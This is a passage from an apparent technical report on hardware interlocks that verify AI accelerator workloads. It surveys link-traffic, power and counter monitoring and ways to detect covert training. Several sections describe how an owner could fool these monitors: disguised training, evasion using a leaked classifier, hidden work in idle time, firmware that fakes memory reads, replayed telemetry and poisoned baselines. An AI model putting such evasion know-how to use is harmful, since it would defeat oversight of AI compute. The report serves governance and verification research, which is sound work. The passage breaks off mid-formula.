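Three research designs sit much closer to the accelerator. They are meant to protect the host's memory from an accelerator that comes from an outside supplier as a black box and may be faulty or malicious.

Many accelerators can read and write that memory directly. The accelerator gets the address of a piece of data from a trusted translation service, and a fast accelerator stores the address so that it can go straight to memory the next time. Without a check on these later requests, the accelerator could use a made-up address to read another program's secrets. *Border Control* (Olson, Power and colleagues, 2015) puts a checkpoint on this path. Its table has two bits for each 4-kilobyte page of memory, one for read permission and one for write permission. All the bits start at zero. When the translation service gives the accelerator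 an address, the checkpoint sets the matching bits according to the operating system's permissions. It blocks any request without permission and alerts the operating system. The table needs only 1 megabyte for 16 GB of memory, and a small cache holds recently used entries.

In simulation, Border Control slowed a highly parallel GPU by 0.15% on average and a less parallel one by 0.84%. A conventional unit that translates and checks every request slowed them by 374% and 85% respectively, largely because the GPU could no longer use its own caches. With Border Control, the caches stayed in use and served most requests, so the checkpoint handled only about one request every nine cycles. Similarly, an interlock outside the package would not have to handle the traffic that stays in HBM.

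Border Control's table has no bit for execute permission. Once data is inside the accelerator, the checkpoint cannot detect whether the accelerator reads it as data or runs it as instructions. This is a serious limitation for an interlock meant to admit only approved kernels, because the interlock would have to rely on the accelerator to keep data and instructions apart.

*Crossing Guard* (Olson, Hill and Wood, 2017) addresses cache coherence, in which processors exchange messages to keep their separate copies of the same data consistent. If an accelerator fails to answer such a message, the host may wait forever. Crossing Guard gives the accelerator a simple set of five requests and translates them into the host's protocol. It rejects messages that contradict earlier ones. If the accelerator takes too long to answer, Crossing Guard answers in its place and reports the error. It can also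 limit how fast the accelerator sends requests. A guarantee processor could use a similar limit where a complete block would be excessive.

The simple interface cut the accelerator's cache logic to 5 states, compared with 24 in a conventional design, according to a summary by Olson and colleagues. Much of the complexity moved into the guard, so an auditor would have to look for mistakes there. When the researchers sent random messages to an early version, they quickly found many errors. They found none in the final version, but they tested it without proving it correct. In simulations with a protocol like AMD's, the guarded cache ran between 9% faster and 4% slower than an unguarded one. With a protocol like Intel's, the simplest version matched the unguarded speed and a more elaborate one was slower.

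The most recent design checks individual blocks of data instead of whole pages. *Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Cheng, Markettos and colleagues, 2025) builds on CHERI, a processor design in which every pointer (the address a program uses to find data) carries unforgeable limits on what the program may reach and do. A hardware unit called the CapChecker receives these limits from the CPU over a separate connection, stores them for up to 256 pointers, and checks each of the accelerator's memory requests against them. It slowed the benchmarks by 1.4% on average, though one very short benchmark took 30% longer, and it added about 15% to the circuit area. The timings come from hardware simulations and the area figure from an FPGA design. The paper does not cover GPUs because they manage memory in more complex ways.

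CapChecker is most precise when the accelerator has a separate port for each block of data. If all requests share one port, CapChecker relies on a label in the address, which a misbehaving accelerator may be able to forge. CapChecker can then still keep different tasks apart, but it cannot reliably separate the data within one task. An interlock on a shared link would probably have the same problem if it relied on the accelerator to label its own traffic.

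### Restraining the owner

Most existing devices protect their owner from others, but a guarantee processor may have to restrict what its owner can do. Petrie and Aarne would allow changes to its rules only if enough of the parties named in advance approve.

| Device | Whom or what it restrains | Who sets its rules or keys |
|---|---|---|
| Military encryptor | Outsiders on the network | A government key authority and the user's security staff |
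| Firewall | Outsiders, and sometimes the owner's staff | Network owner |
| Data diode | Anyone trying to send data the wrong way | Owner, by choosing the direction at installation |
| Azure FPGA | Customers' virtual machines | Microsoft, through software on the server |
| Nitro card | Customers and, according to Amazon, its own staff | Amazon |
| Border Control, Crossing Guard | The accelerator | The host's operating system |
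| CapChecker | Programs on the accelerator | Programs on the CPU, through a trusted driver |
| Guarantee processor | The accelerator's owner | Parties named in advance |

Several conveniences of these devices would become weaknesses if the owner were the adversary. Microsoft's server software supplies the FPGA's encryption keys, so the same arrangement in a guarantee processor would give the owner the keys. If a faulty program on the FPGA cuts a server off, Microsoft can restart the server through a separate management connection, and the FPGA returns to a basic configuration that lets traffic pass. During maintenance, Azure moves traffic to a software path so that customers stay connected. Microsoft needs these ways around the FPGA to keep its service reliable, but a guarantee processor would have to omit them or let someone other than the owner control them. The three research designs have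 a similar problem because their security depends on the host's operating system, which the owner of an AI data centre controls.

Military encryptors are a partial exception. The military unit that holds one does not produce its own keys, and the encryptor typically erases them if it detects tampering. But an army gains little by breaking its own encryptor, whereas an AI developer that defeats an interlock gains unrestricted use of its accelerators. Erasing the keys also leaves the computers behind the encryptor in working order. The measured speeds of all these devices are better evidence for the proposal than their security records, because few of their designers had to defend against an owner with tools and plenty of time.

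### Proprietary and faster links

Microsoft could insert its FPGA without redesigning the NIC or the switch because Ethernet is a public standard. NVLink belongs to NVIDIA, so an outside group could not easily build a relay for it without the company's help. Coherence protocols are also often proprietary and differ between manufacturers, so Olson and colleagues assume that the host's designer would build Crossing Guard. NVIDIA could in principle build the high-speed part of an NVLink interlock and let others build the guarantee processor, but the verifier would then have to trust NVIDIA's part or find a way to audit it.

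AI accelerator links are also much faster than the connections these earlier devices were built for. Microsoft's first boards handled 40 Gb/s in each direction and the second generation 50. NVIDIA specifies Rubin's scale-out networking at 1.6 Tb/s per GPU, 40 times as fast as the first boards. It currently specifies NVLink at 3 TB/s per GPU, reduced from 3.6, or 1.5 TB/s in each direction, which is 300 times as fast as those boards. A 1,500-byte packet takes 300 nanoseconds to arrive at 40 Gb/s but only about 1 nanosecond at NVLink's rate, so an interlock there would have to process many packets in parallel. The gap is less worrying for NICs, because current models already encrypt traffic in dedicated hardware. The research checkpoints sit on internal memory paths, which are faster than Microsoft's network links, but the GPU in the Border Control simulation had a peak memory bandwidth of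 180 GB/s, less than an eighth of what one Rubin GPU can send over NVLink.

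## What the processor can observe on each link

A guarantee processor can observe four kinds of evidence on a link: which devices communicate with each other, how much data they send, when they send it, and what the data contain. The first three don't require reading the data, so the processor can often still observe them when the owner encrypts the traffic. The table lists what each kind could reveal during training and serving. Most entries are inferences from how models run, not results of tests with a guarantee processor.

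| Link | Who | How much | When | Contents, if readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host interface | Which CPU controls the accelerator | Little in either case, unless the KV cache moves to the CPU's memory | Rate of kernel launches and of output | Kernels, commands, input and output tokens |
| Scale-up link | Which GPUs share a layer or a set of experts | Number of tokens in process at once | Forward and backward passes | Partial sums, activations |
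| Scale-out network | Which servers work on one job, and so its size | Size of the gradients, and so roughly of the model | Length of a training step | Gradients, checkpoints, some activations |

### Kernels, activations and gradients

On the host interface, the contents of the traffic are the most informative thing the processor can observe. Ordinary serving does not use kernels that update a model's weights, so the arrival of one is strong evidence of training, provided the accelerator runs what it receives. The processor has to capture the kernel's code the first time the host sends it, because later launches don't include it.

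Most training traffic takes the scale-up links. *UB-Mesh* (2025), a proposal for a data-centre network, attributes about 97% of it to tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's matrices across GPUs, and sequence parallelism, which splits the text. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the size of a tensor-parallel message by multiplying the number of sequences in the batch, the tokens in each sequence, the model's width (how many values represent one token between layers) and the bytes per value. In basic tensor parallelism, each layer needs two all-reduces of this size in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass.

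For a model with a width of 16,384 and two-byte values, a training sequence of 8,192 tokens produces messages of 268 MB. Decoding for 100 users handles 100 tokens at a time, so its messages are about 3.3 MB. Prefill is much harder to distinguish from training, because a prompt of 8,192 tokens also produces messages of 268 MB. The remaining difference is that training has a backward pass. In an example from Avesani and colleagues, the backward pass takes twice as long as the forward pass, so the all-reduces come every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds in the backward pass.

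The scale-out network usually carries the traffic from pipeline parallelism and data parallelism. In pipeline parallelism, each group of GPUs holds some of the layers and passes activations to the next group. In data parallelism, copies of the model average their gradients once per weight update. If *p* GPUs do this with a ring all-reduce, in which each GPU passes pieces of the data to its neighbour, each sends 2(*p* − 1)/*p* times the size of the gradients. A model with 128 million parameters has 256 MB of two-byte gradients, so each of eight GPUs sends 448 MB. A processor could reverse this calculation to estimate the size of an unknown model, but it would need the number format and details of how the owner had divided the model.

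The software that organises these exchanges can also use a tree instead of a ring, which changes each GPU's partners without changing the total traffic. A map of partners is therefore better evidence of which GPUs work together than of what they are doing. The timing of the traffic gives some evidence of what they are doing. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) contrasts the predictable bursts of language-model training with the random fine-scale variation of ordinary cloud traffic.

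### Training and serving the same model

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates the traffic from training Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. It assumes that training uses two-byte BF16 numbers and that each pod of 128 H100s holds one copy of the model. In data-parallel training, a pod sends out its gradients after every batch and receives the average across all pods. The gradients take up about 810 GB and a batch takes 6.2 seconds, so the pod needs about 131 GB/s in each direction. The pod also receives text, but 131,072 tokens per batch at 17 bits each add only 45 KB/s.

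Scher and Thiergart estimate serving traffic by scaling Meta's published results for 16 GPUs up to a pod of 128. A pod doing prefill would receive about 40,000 tokens a second, or 85 KB/s, and one doing decoding would send about 17 KB/s. Gradients take roughly 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as prompts. Throughput may not scale in proportion to the number of GPUs, and a ring all-reduce would nearly double the training figure, but neither correction comes close to removing the gap.

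The gap between training and serving traffic is much smaller if the processor sits at the edge of a server instead of the edge of a pod. At this precision the model does not fit on a server with eight H100s, so even serving has to move activations between servers. If two servers split the layers between them, one sends the other 16,384 two-byte values per token, about 33 KB, which comes to 164 MB/s at 5,000 tokens a second. The training pod's gradients, spread evenly over its 16 servers, come to 8.2 GB/s per server, only 50 times as much.

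A single large transfer is weak evidence of training, since loading the model for serving also brings 810 GB into the pod. But loading happens occasionally and in one direction, whereas training sends gradients in both directions every few seconds.

### Taps at the chip and at the server

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that has not had formal peer review, examines where a verifier could collect this evidence. In the proposed scheme, tamper-evident taps log a random sample of everything that enters or leaves each accelerator, including kernels. The verifier analyses the samples on chips that both sides have secured. It reruns some kernels to check its understanding of what their instructions do, then tries to establish that the cluster ran the declared program and nothing else. Baker and colleagues call this last step unsolved.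 The verifier would also have to rule out hidden connections that bypass the taps, perhaps with inspections and cameras.

Storing all the traffic is impractical because a tap on a 100 GB/s link would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that stores fingerprints of a cluster's external traffic. Random sampling works well for gradients, which cross the link repeatedly, but a tap that keeps a thousandth of the traffic would probably miss a kernel that crosses only once. A sensible design would keep every kernel and sample the much larger flow of activations and gradients.

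A chip-level tap would sit on the accelerator's connection to HBM or on its links to other accelerators. Baker and colleagues consider this very difficult because it would require replacing or modifying leading-edge parts that carry terabytes per second and are either proprietary or sealed in the package.

Server-level taps, on NICs or network switches, are easier to implement because they handle around 100 GB/s, the specifications are more open, and operators can replace the parts. But they observe less traffic, and Baker and colleagues suggest that they may serve better as a supplement to rerunning declared work than as an independent guarantee. They miss more in a rack like the NVL72, because traffic that would cross NICs between eight-GPU servers can stay on NVLink.

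### Classifying workloads from traffic

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that a classifier could recognise frontier training by the number of accelerators, their steady high use and their communication patterns, using measurements from chips or network switches. The best evidence that switch measurements are enough for part of this comes from a commercial tool that finds slow training jobs on a cloud platform whose customers keep their configurations private (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, *LLMPrism*, 2025). The tool's main input is a list of transfers with the source, destination, start time, size and duration of each, and it does not read their contents.

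LLMPrism first groups GPUs that exchange data, on the assumption that GPUs in different jobs never do. The switches cannot record tensor-parallel traffic inside a server, so the system merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers. It then uses changes in the time between transfers to find where each training step begins and ends. If the transfers between two GPUs in a step are normally all the same size, it labels the pair as pipeline-parallel, and otherwise as data-parallel. Finally, it corrects some mistakes by applying the rule that if GPU A averages gradients with B, and B with C, then A and C must belong to the same data-parallel group.

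The system found 19 jobs on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, and the researchers confirmed them with the users. In tests on five other jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, one minute of records was enough to label every pair correctly, compared with 96% of pairs without the final check. In another 1,024-GPU job, the reconstructed timeline differed from the training software's records by at most 0.3%.

These results are good evidence that a processor on the scale-out network could work out a job's size, its parallelism and the timing of its steps. They are much weaker evidence that it could detect training, because LLMPrism was tested only on training jobs and not on telling them apart from serving. The users also had no reason to hide what they were doing.

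*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) uses features of encrypted packets in cloud language model traffic to infer which model is answering, the category of a prompt, or the task several AI agents are collaborating on. The classifier chooses from a fixed list of possibilities and has labelled examples of each. A verifier would not have such examples if the owner ran something new.

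*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether training can be distinguished from other work, though it uses NVIDIA's on-chip counters instead of captured traffic. Two of the nine counters measure PCIe traffic, one for each direction, and the rest measure quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, including 421 runs of disguised training. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time overall, but it mistook about 3% of other work for training. Across 10,000 accelerators serving models, that rate would produce about 300 false alarms in every 30-second window.

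### Owners who adapt

A classifier trained on ordinary workloads learns what training usually looks like, including features that make training efficient but aren't necessary for it. For example, developers exchange gradients at regular intervals to keep the GPUs busy. An owner who wants to mislead the classifier can vary the intervals, add meaningless traffic to inference so that it resembles training, or mix training with real users' requests. The owner can also test each disguise in private first. Some of the difference between training and inference may disappear even without deception. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to separate as their designs converge.

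In Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, the first classifier, trained only on ordinary workloads, detected between 6% and 96% of disguised training in the first round, depending on the disguise, and between 0% and 91% in the second. Retraining on other disguises raised detection of unfamiliar ones to 59–100% in the first round and 80–100% in the second.

The researchers then gave the evader a copy of the classifier. One program trained only while the copy put the probability of training below 30%, and switched to other work when the estimate rose. The evader's tactics escaped detection up to 94% of the time. Even after further retraining, the classifier caught only 43–87% of unfamiliar attacks of this kind. Rahman and Tajdari treat the leak of a classifier as a disaster scenario, equivalent to an infiltration of the regulator. With a guarantee processor, evaders may normally have access to the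 classifier, because Petrie and Aarne want the system to be open source. Keeping the classifier secret would make evasion harder, but it would also prevent the owner from checking what the classifier detects.

Detection was much better when training used several GPUs, at 99.6% or above for all four disguises, including disguises the classifier had not been trained on. This is encouraging because large training runs need many GPUs, although no test used more than eight. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the improvement partly to the distinctive traffic on NVLink. But none of their nine counters measures NVLink, so the classifier can only have detected that traffic's indirect effects.

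An owner can also reduce the amount of traffic. In experiments that Scher and Thiergart review, groups of GPUs trained separately for 100 or more steps between exchanges with little loss of performance, on models of up to 1.1 billion parameters. Another method compressed gradients 117-fold when adapting an existing model. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the two methods together could cut traffic roughly 10,000-fold, though they note that simply multiplying the reductions is imprecise. The pod in the earlier example would then need 13.1 MB/s for gradients instead of 131 GB/s.

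At the edge of the pod, that is still about 150 times the prompt traffic. Per server, it is less than 1 MB/s, far below the 164 MB/s of activations that serving sent between two servers. A server-level processor could instead look for activations going one way and their gradients coming back, but an owner with larger racks could keep both on NVLink. Computation that stays inside a package produces no traffic to classify.

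Disguising the timing may take more compute. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a detector that looks for the rhythm of training steps in a simulated data centre's power draw. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the detector, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also raised the compute needed to reach the same quality by 93% to 267%. It would probably work less well on a link, because varying the work changes the interval between gradient exchanges but not their size, which depends on the number of parameters.

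Power measurements on single GPUs also identify workloads fairly reliably. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and other computing on models not used to train the classifier. It also tests four ways of making training look like inference. For three of them, a detector trained on the other disguises detected at least 99% of the disguised training workloads. An owner who altered the traffic to deceive a processor on the links would therefore also have to disguise the power draw if the verifier had a trustworthy power meter.

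## What happens inside the package that the processor cannot see

Suppose an accelerator can do two different computations that exchange the same data with the outside at the same times. A guarantee processor on the links receives identical evidence in both cases, so it has to reach the same verdict, however good its classifier is. If the rules permit one computation and forbid the other, that verdict is wrong for one of them. Randomizing the checks does not help, because the processor would then flag the permitted computation with the same probability as the forbidden one.

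How often such pairs arise depends on the design. If an interlock reads everything from a clean start and the accelerator follows its instructions, the inputs determine almost everything that happens inside, and the processor could in principle repeat the whole computation. It would need as much computing power as the accelerator to do so, which is why proposals call for recomputing only samples. The accelerator may also deviate from its instructions, and some inputs may bypass the interlock, as they do when it sits in a NIC at the edge of a rack.

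### What stays inside

Weights, activations and the KV cache move between HBM and the compute dies without crossing an external link. Many intermediate results don't reach HBM, because the chip keeps them in its registers and caches until it has used them. Circuits on the chip also assign kernels to arithmetic units and divide time between programs that share the accelerator.

The management processors run their own firmware. Altered firmware on a processor with full access to the chip could in principle start work without a command on the host interface. According to Petrie and Aarne, the security code on these processors appears to be formally verified, meaning there is a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, but such a proof covers only the code that was checked.

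The processor also cannot see how many operations the accelerator performs. A command of a few dozen bytes can start the multiplication of two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, which takes 2 × 8,192³, or about 1.1 trillion, operations. The processor can calculate this number from the matrix sizes in the command, provided the accelerator does the multiplication once. If a kernel repeats its work until a condition is met, the processor cannot calculate the total from the command alone.

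The table shows the ratio of peak HBM bandwidth to the peak bandwidth of each external link. The link figures include both directions, to match the HBM figures.

| HBM bandwidth divided by that of | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| NVLink-C2C (one GPU's half of the shared link) | no such link in ordinary servers | 21 |
| NICs | not given | 48 |
| PCIe | 23 | 75 |
| All links that leave the package, together | 2.9 | 4.6 |

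Even at full speed, all the links out of a Rubin package together would carry less than a quarter of the traffic that HBM can. The real share is usually much smaller, especially during decoding. A complete record of HBM traffic would still leave out most of the arithmetic. By Petrie and Aarne's figures, an H100 can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, or about 660 for every byte that HBM can deliver.

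### A model that trains on its own output

Some training needs hardly any outside data. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model can attempt mathematical problems, a program can check the answers, and training can make the successful attempts more likely. If the model, the checker and the training software fit in one package, none of the data has to cross a link.

A common training recipe needs about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight and eight for two running averages. Rubin's 288 GB could therefore hold a model of up to 18 billion parameters during training, though activations also need memory and would lower that limit. The model could be several times larger with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

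An interlock on the host interface would still have some evidence, because the CPU normally launches each kernel separately, including those for the backward pass. The owner could avoid most of these launch commands by running one kernel that loops for days, though a processor could treat such a kernel as suspicious. A processor at the edge of a rack would receive no launch commands, and the model hidden from it could be much larger.

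Computation hidden inside one package matters little for limits on frontier training. A US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take a single H100 about 1,600 years at its peak eight-bit rate. A ban on all training, or on adapting an existing model for a dangerous purpose, is much easier to break inside one package.

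Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could split a large workload into smaller ones that look innocuous. However, the pieces have to exchange gradients or weights to produce a single model, and that exchange crosses the links. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or doing unrelated work such as climate modelling. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt from monitoring. Shavit suggested restricting the connections between exempt chips so that nobody could use them for large-scale training, and an interlock would be well suited to enforcing this.

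A processor on the links could also catch the results of covert work as they leave the package. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* claims only that a tap on a data centre's outer network makes it harder to export such results, not that it directly prevents the work. Exporting a new 18-billion-parameter model would mean moving 36 GB of weights, at two bytes each, but an owner who serves the model from the same package never has to export them.

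### Kernels that depend on data in memory

A processor that admits only approved kernels still has to know what those kernels will do with the data they find. The standard routine for matrix multiplication computes

C ← αAB + βC

where A, B and C are matrices and α and β are ordinary numbers. In inference, A might hold activations and B weights, while C receives the output. Suppose instead that A and B hold a layer's inputs and the error signals from the backward pass, and that C holds the weights. With a small negative α and β equal to 1, the same routine performs a training update. This is the simplest form of gradient descent. The methods that developers prefer for large models need more steps, but those steps also consist of ordinary arithmetic on arrays. The arrival of a special weight-update kernel is therefore good evidence of training only when the owner uses the usual software.

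The processor could miss changes to the weights even if it watched for commands that write to their addresses. Some standard routines read the addresses they use from a list in memory, and an earlier kernel may have written that list. The same command could then produce an output or change the weights, depending on the list's contents. An owner could also write a kernel that treats numbers in memory as instructions, which would put an interpreter inside an approved program.

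The processor cannot reject every kernel whose behaviour depends on data, because legitimate models use such kernels. In a mixture-of-experts model, the data determine which experts process each token, and Petrie and Aarne point out that no fixed description written in advance can capture this. They also cite Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding non-trivial questions about a program's behaviour from its code. They leave open how much this limit matters for accelerators. It is probably less serious than it sounds, because the theorem is about arbitrary programs, and a processor could refuse any kernel it cannot analyse. Refusals would mostly affect developers who write unusual kernels.

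### Extra work in idle time

An accelerator serving a model has spare capacity because its arithmetic units spend much of decoding waiting for data from HBM, and because user demand varies during the day. Its owner could use this capacity for hidden work while the declared service responds normally.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work a machine could do alongside its declared work. If the declared work uses a fraction *h* of the machine's capacity, the hidden work can reach at most (1 − *h*)γ times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format, where γ is the speed of the hidden format relative to the declared one. An A100, the predecessor of the H100, has a peak of 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers, so γ is 2. An A100 that is half busy with 16-bit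 work could therefore hide as many 8-bit operations as it could do 16-bit operations in the whole period. These speeds are published peaks, and the researchers' own kernels achieved a γ of only 1.25.

Hidden work might slow the declared service, but the owner can declare a slower service from the start. To detect this, the verifier would need to know how fast the service could have run. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable use of a cluster as an open research problem.

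Another approach is to fill the idle time. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tests four kinds of task that load the arithmetic units or occupy memory, and measures how other work on the same GPU affects these tasks. An interlock could conveniently send such tasks and time the answers. But the tasks run on hardware the owner controls and use capacity the owner may want for legitimate work.

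### Reading HBM by DMA

A guarantee processor could also try to look inside the package by reading HBM. It sends the accelerator an address over PCIe, and the accelerator's memory controllers fetch the contents and return them over the same link. Petrie and Aarne would use these reads to check claims about a model's architecture and to take snapshots for later audits. Snapshots would help detect the model that trains on its own output, because training changes the weights, while serving leaves them the same.

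Copying all 288 GB of Rubin's memory over PCIe, at 128 GB/s in each direction, takes at least 2.25 seconds, long enough for the compute dies to go through the entire memory 150 times. A full snapshot therefore mixes contents from different moments unless the processor first stops the accelerator. Reading a random 1% takes only about 23 milliseconds. That sample should be enough to detect full training, which changes nearly every weight, but it could easily miss a small LoRA addition.

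The processor also has to know what each address contains to interpret its DMA reads. *CloakLM* (2026) proposes obfuscating the layout of GPU memory to protect models from theft, which would make the reads harder to interpret. Even a perfect snapshot of memory would not show how many operations the accelerator had done since the last one.

A more serious difficulty is that the reply comes from the device under inspection. Petrie and Aarne concede that a sophisticated actor might falsify it. Altered firmware could, for instance, redirect every read to a harmless copy of the model. They leave to future research how hard it would be to fake a whole workload with false DMA reads but genuine network traffic, and whether placing the processor in HBM or on the chip would be much safer.

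An interlock should make falsification harder, although this is inferred from the design and not from tests. If the processor recorded a hash of the weights when they arrived, the accelerator would have to keep an unchanged copy to satisfy later reads. The processor could also fill unused memory with random numbers and ask for some of them back. An accelerator that had used the space for something else could not reproduce the numbers, and fetching them from elsewhere would create traffic at the interlock. Data could still be hidden in the KV cache, because its contents change constantly and the processor cannot predict them without repeating the model's calculations.

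All of this assumes the accelerator allows the reads, and Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that NVIDIA's confidential computing did not allow them. They thought NVIDIA might have to change this anyway to make the protection efficient across several servers.

On the newer Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell accelerators, confidential computing encrypts traffic on PCIe and on NVLink connections between protected GPUs, according to *CloakLM*. The contents of HBM remain unencrypted because decrypting the weights at every use would be too slow, so access controls keep unauthorised code out. Since these controls, rather than encryption, block DMA reads, NVIDIA could presumably permit them for an approved guarantee processor. It is unclear whether Blackwell or Rubin accepts reads from another company's device while confidential computing is on. NVIDIA's description of the protected environment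 in a Vera Rubin rack does not mention another company's NIC. For now, a verifier may have to choose between DMA reads with confidential computing off and NVIDIA's attestation with it on.

### Performance counters

Performance counters are registers in the accelerator that count events such as arithmetic instructions and memory accesses. They could supply the missing operation count, which the processor could compare with the number of operations the declared kernels should need.

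Reading detailed counters with current tools greatly slows the workload. Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE, a system that reads 24 counters for each kernel, identified types of inference workload with 87–93% accuracy but added 1,200–5,300% to the running time. WAVE relied on a tool for debugging kernels, so circuits designed for continuous monitoring might add much less. It did not try to separate training from inference, so its accuracy cannot be compared with that of Rahman and Tajdari's own classifier, which used basic telemetry.

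That telemetry adds no measurable overhead. A classifier trained on one model of data-centre GPU was consistently more than 90% accurate on another, though transfer between consumer and data-centre GPUs was weaker. But the experiments assume that the owner cannot change the readings or feed the monitor false ones. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an owner who controls the software could replay readings from a permitted workload while running a forbidden one, and improving the classifier would not reveal this. Counters are therefore most useful to a verifier who already trusts the accelerator.

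### Power measurement

A meter outside the package can measure current without relying on the accelerator's own reports. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 and found that the optimiser update, the step that changes the weights, was particularly easy to recognise. The update depends mainly on memory bandwidth, so the arithmetic units are less active and the current dips briefly. A self-contained training run would produce this dip even if it sent nothing over the links.

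The hardest of the four disguises to detect mixed short LoRA updates with ordinary inference. A classifier trained on the other three caught it only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the dip raised this to at least 98%. The four disguises cut training speed by 28–69% compared with ordinary full training.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that needs no examples of training. The verifier records the current during declared work, and a monitor later raises an alarm if the current looks different from that recording. In the idle-time case, where training ran as a second process alongside declared inference, the monitor flagged every five-second window. In a separate test, training alternated with inference in 188 episodes lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected them all, with a median delay of 3 seconds,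 and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The recordings of declared work are the weak point. When Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold, detection of the hardest hidden run fell from 100% to zero. The monitor raised no extra alarms on declared work, so the verifier would have had no warning. An interlock that admitted only known kernels during the recording might prevent this. The experiment also used only one GPU and one small model with 168 million parameters, and the disguises did not adapt to the monitor. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, since the method does not distinguish training from other unexpected computing.

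Recognising a kind of work is easier than measuring how much of it took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham assume a perfect meter and a verifier who knows that the declared work really ran, and in which number format. The energy per operation still varies, because some numbers make more transistors switch than others. Hidden work can use the resulting uncertainty:

hidden operations ≤ [(*r*ₕ − *r*ₗ) × declared operations + *E*] / *r*꜀

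Here *r*ₕ and *r*ₗ are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, *E* is the uncertainty in the energy that the machine uses for everything else, and *r*꜀ is the lowest energy per hidden operation. On A100s, 16-bit operations use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each, and hidden 8-bit ones as little as 0.51. The most work could be hidden when declared work fills 42% of the machine. It could reach 1.16 times what the machine can do in the declared format over the whole period. Above 42%, less time is free for hidden work.

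That figure assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheater at once. In actual runs, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity while drawing the same energy as an honest run. The upper limit falls to 0.34 if the verifier can rerun the declared work on similar hardware at a known clock speed. It falls to 0.059 if, in addition, the verifier can rule out the lowest idle power and the hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the transformer layers the researchers measured.

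Rerunning the work leaves the limit at about 1 if the clock speed is unknown, because the owner could run the chip at a different speed and voltage, which would change the energy per operation. The researchers suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock. An interlock could perhaps estimate the clock speed from how long known kernels take, but only if no hidden work was slowing them down.

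## Checking declared work and counting computation across accelerators

A guarantee processor on an accelerator's links cannot distinguish two computations that send and receive the same data over those links. But it can require the owner to declare which computation the accelerator is doing, and then test the declaration. To hide a training run, the owner would then have to invent a complete account of other work, with inputs and results that agree at every step.

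### Declaring the compute graph

Petrie and Aarne propose that the owner describe the work as a compute graph, an ordered record of operations on blocks of memory. Each entry is a calculation, such as a matrix multiplication, or a transfer of data, possibly to another accelerator. Every step that produced a trained model can be found by following the entries back from it. Petrie and colleagues call the result a "receipt" for the data and the processing.

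An entry includes the operation, the blocks it reads and writes, and their dimensions and number format. It doesn't have to specify how the kernel performs the operation, so the description language can be simpler than a programming language. The list of permitted operations could also be fairly short, because accelerators are specialised. Google's TPUs, for example, mainly do matrix operations, ordinary arithmetic and a few functions such as exponentials.

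In a static declaration, the owner supplies the whole graph, and the processor can check it against the rules before the work starts. Common software such as PyTorch can already produce such graphs. Static declaration suits models that run the same steps whatever the input, but not mixture-of-experts models, whose routing depends on the data. In a dynamic declaration, the CPU or the accelerator reports each operation as it happens. The processor doesn't have to predict what a program will do, because the record contains only the operations that took place. However, it may discover a violation only after the work has begun.

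A stricter option is to let developers use the accelerator only through approved software. This software could leave out functions that a forbidden workload needs, or require developers to enter the size of their model before running it. Developers would have to adapt their work to this software. If its designers started from existing software such as PyTorch, they would also inherit code that wasn't written to resist attack.

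Petrie and Aarne think dynamic declaration would be the most significant breakthrough but needs a lot of research first. They estimate about 20 person-years for the description language and the checks, and about four more for tools that translate kernels into that language. The translation matters because an owner can label any kernel "matrix multiplication". Baker and colleagues outline two unfinished methods for comparing kernels with declared code. The verifier could work out which kernels the code should produce, perhaps with a compiler that both sides trust, or try to reconstruct the code from the kernels.

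### Recomputing random samples

The interlock can check declared transfers on the link, where authentication shows which device sent the data. Calculations are harder to check. If the verifier trusts the accelerator to follow its instructions, reading the kernels is enough. Otherwise, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the processor recompute a random portion of the results and compare it with what the accelerator returned.

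Suppose a fraction *f* of the declared operations is false, and the processor checks *k* operations that it picks independently and at random. Each check misses the false operations with probability 1 − *f*, so all *k* checks miss them with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ. The probability of finding at least one is therefore

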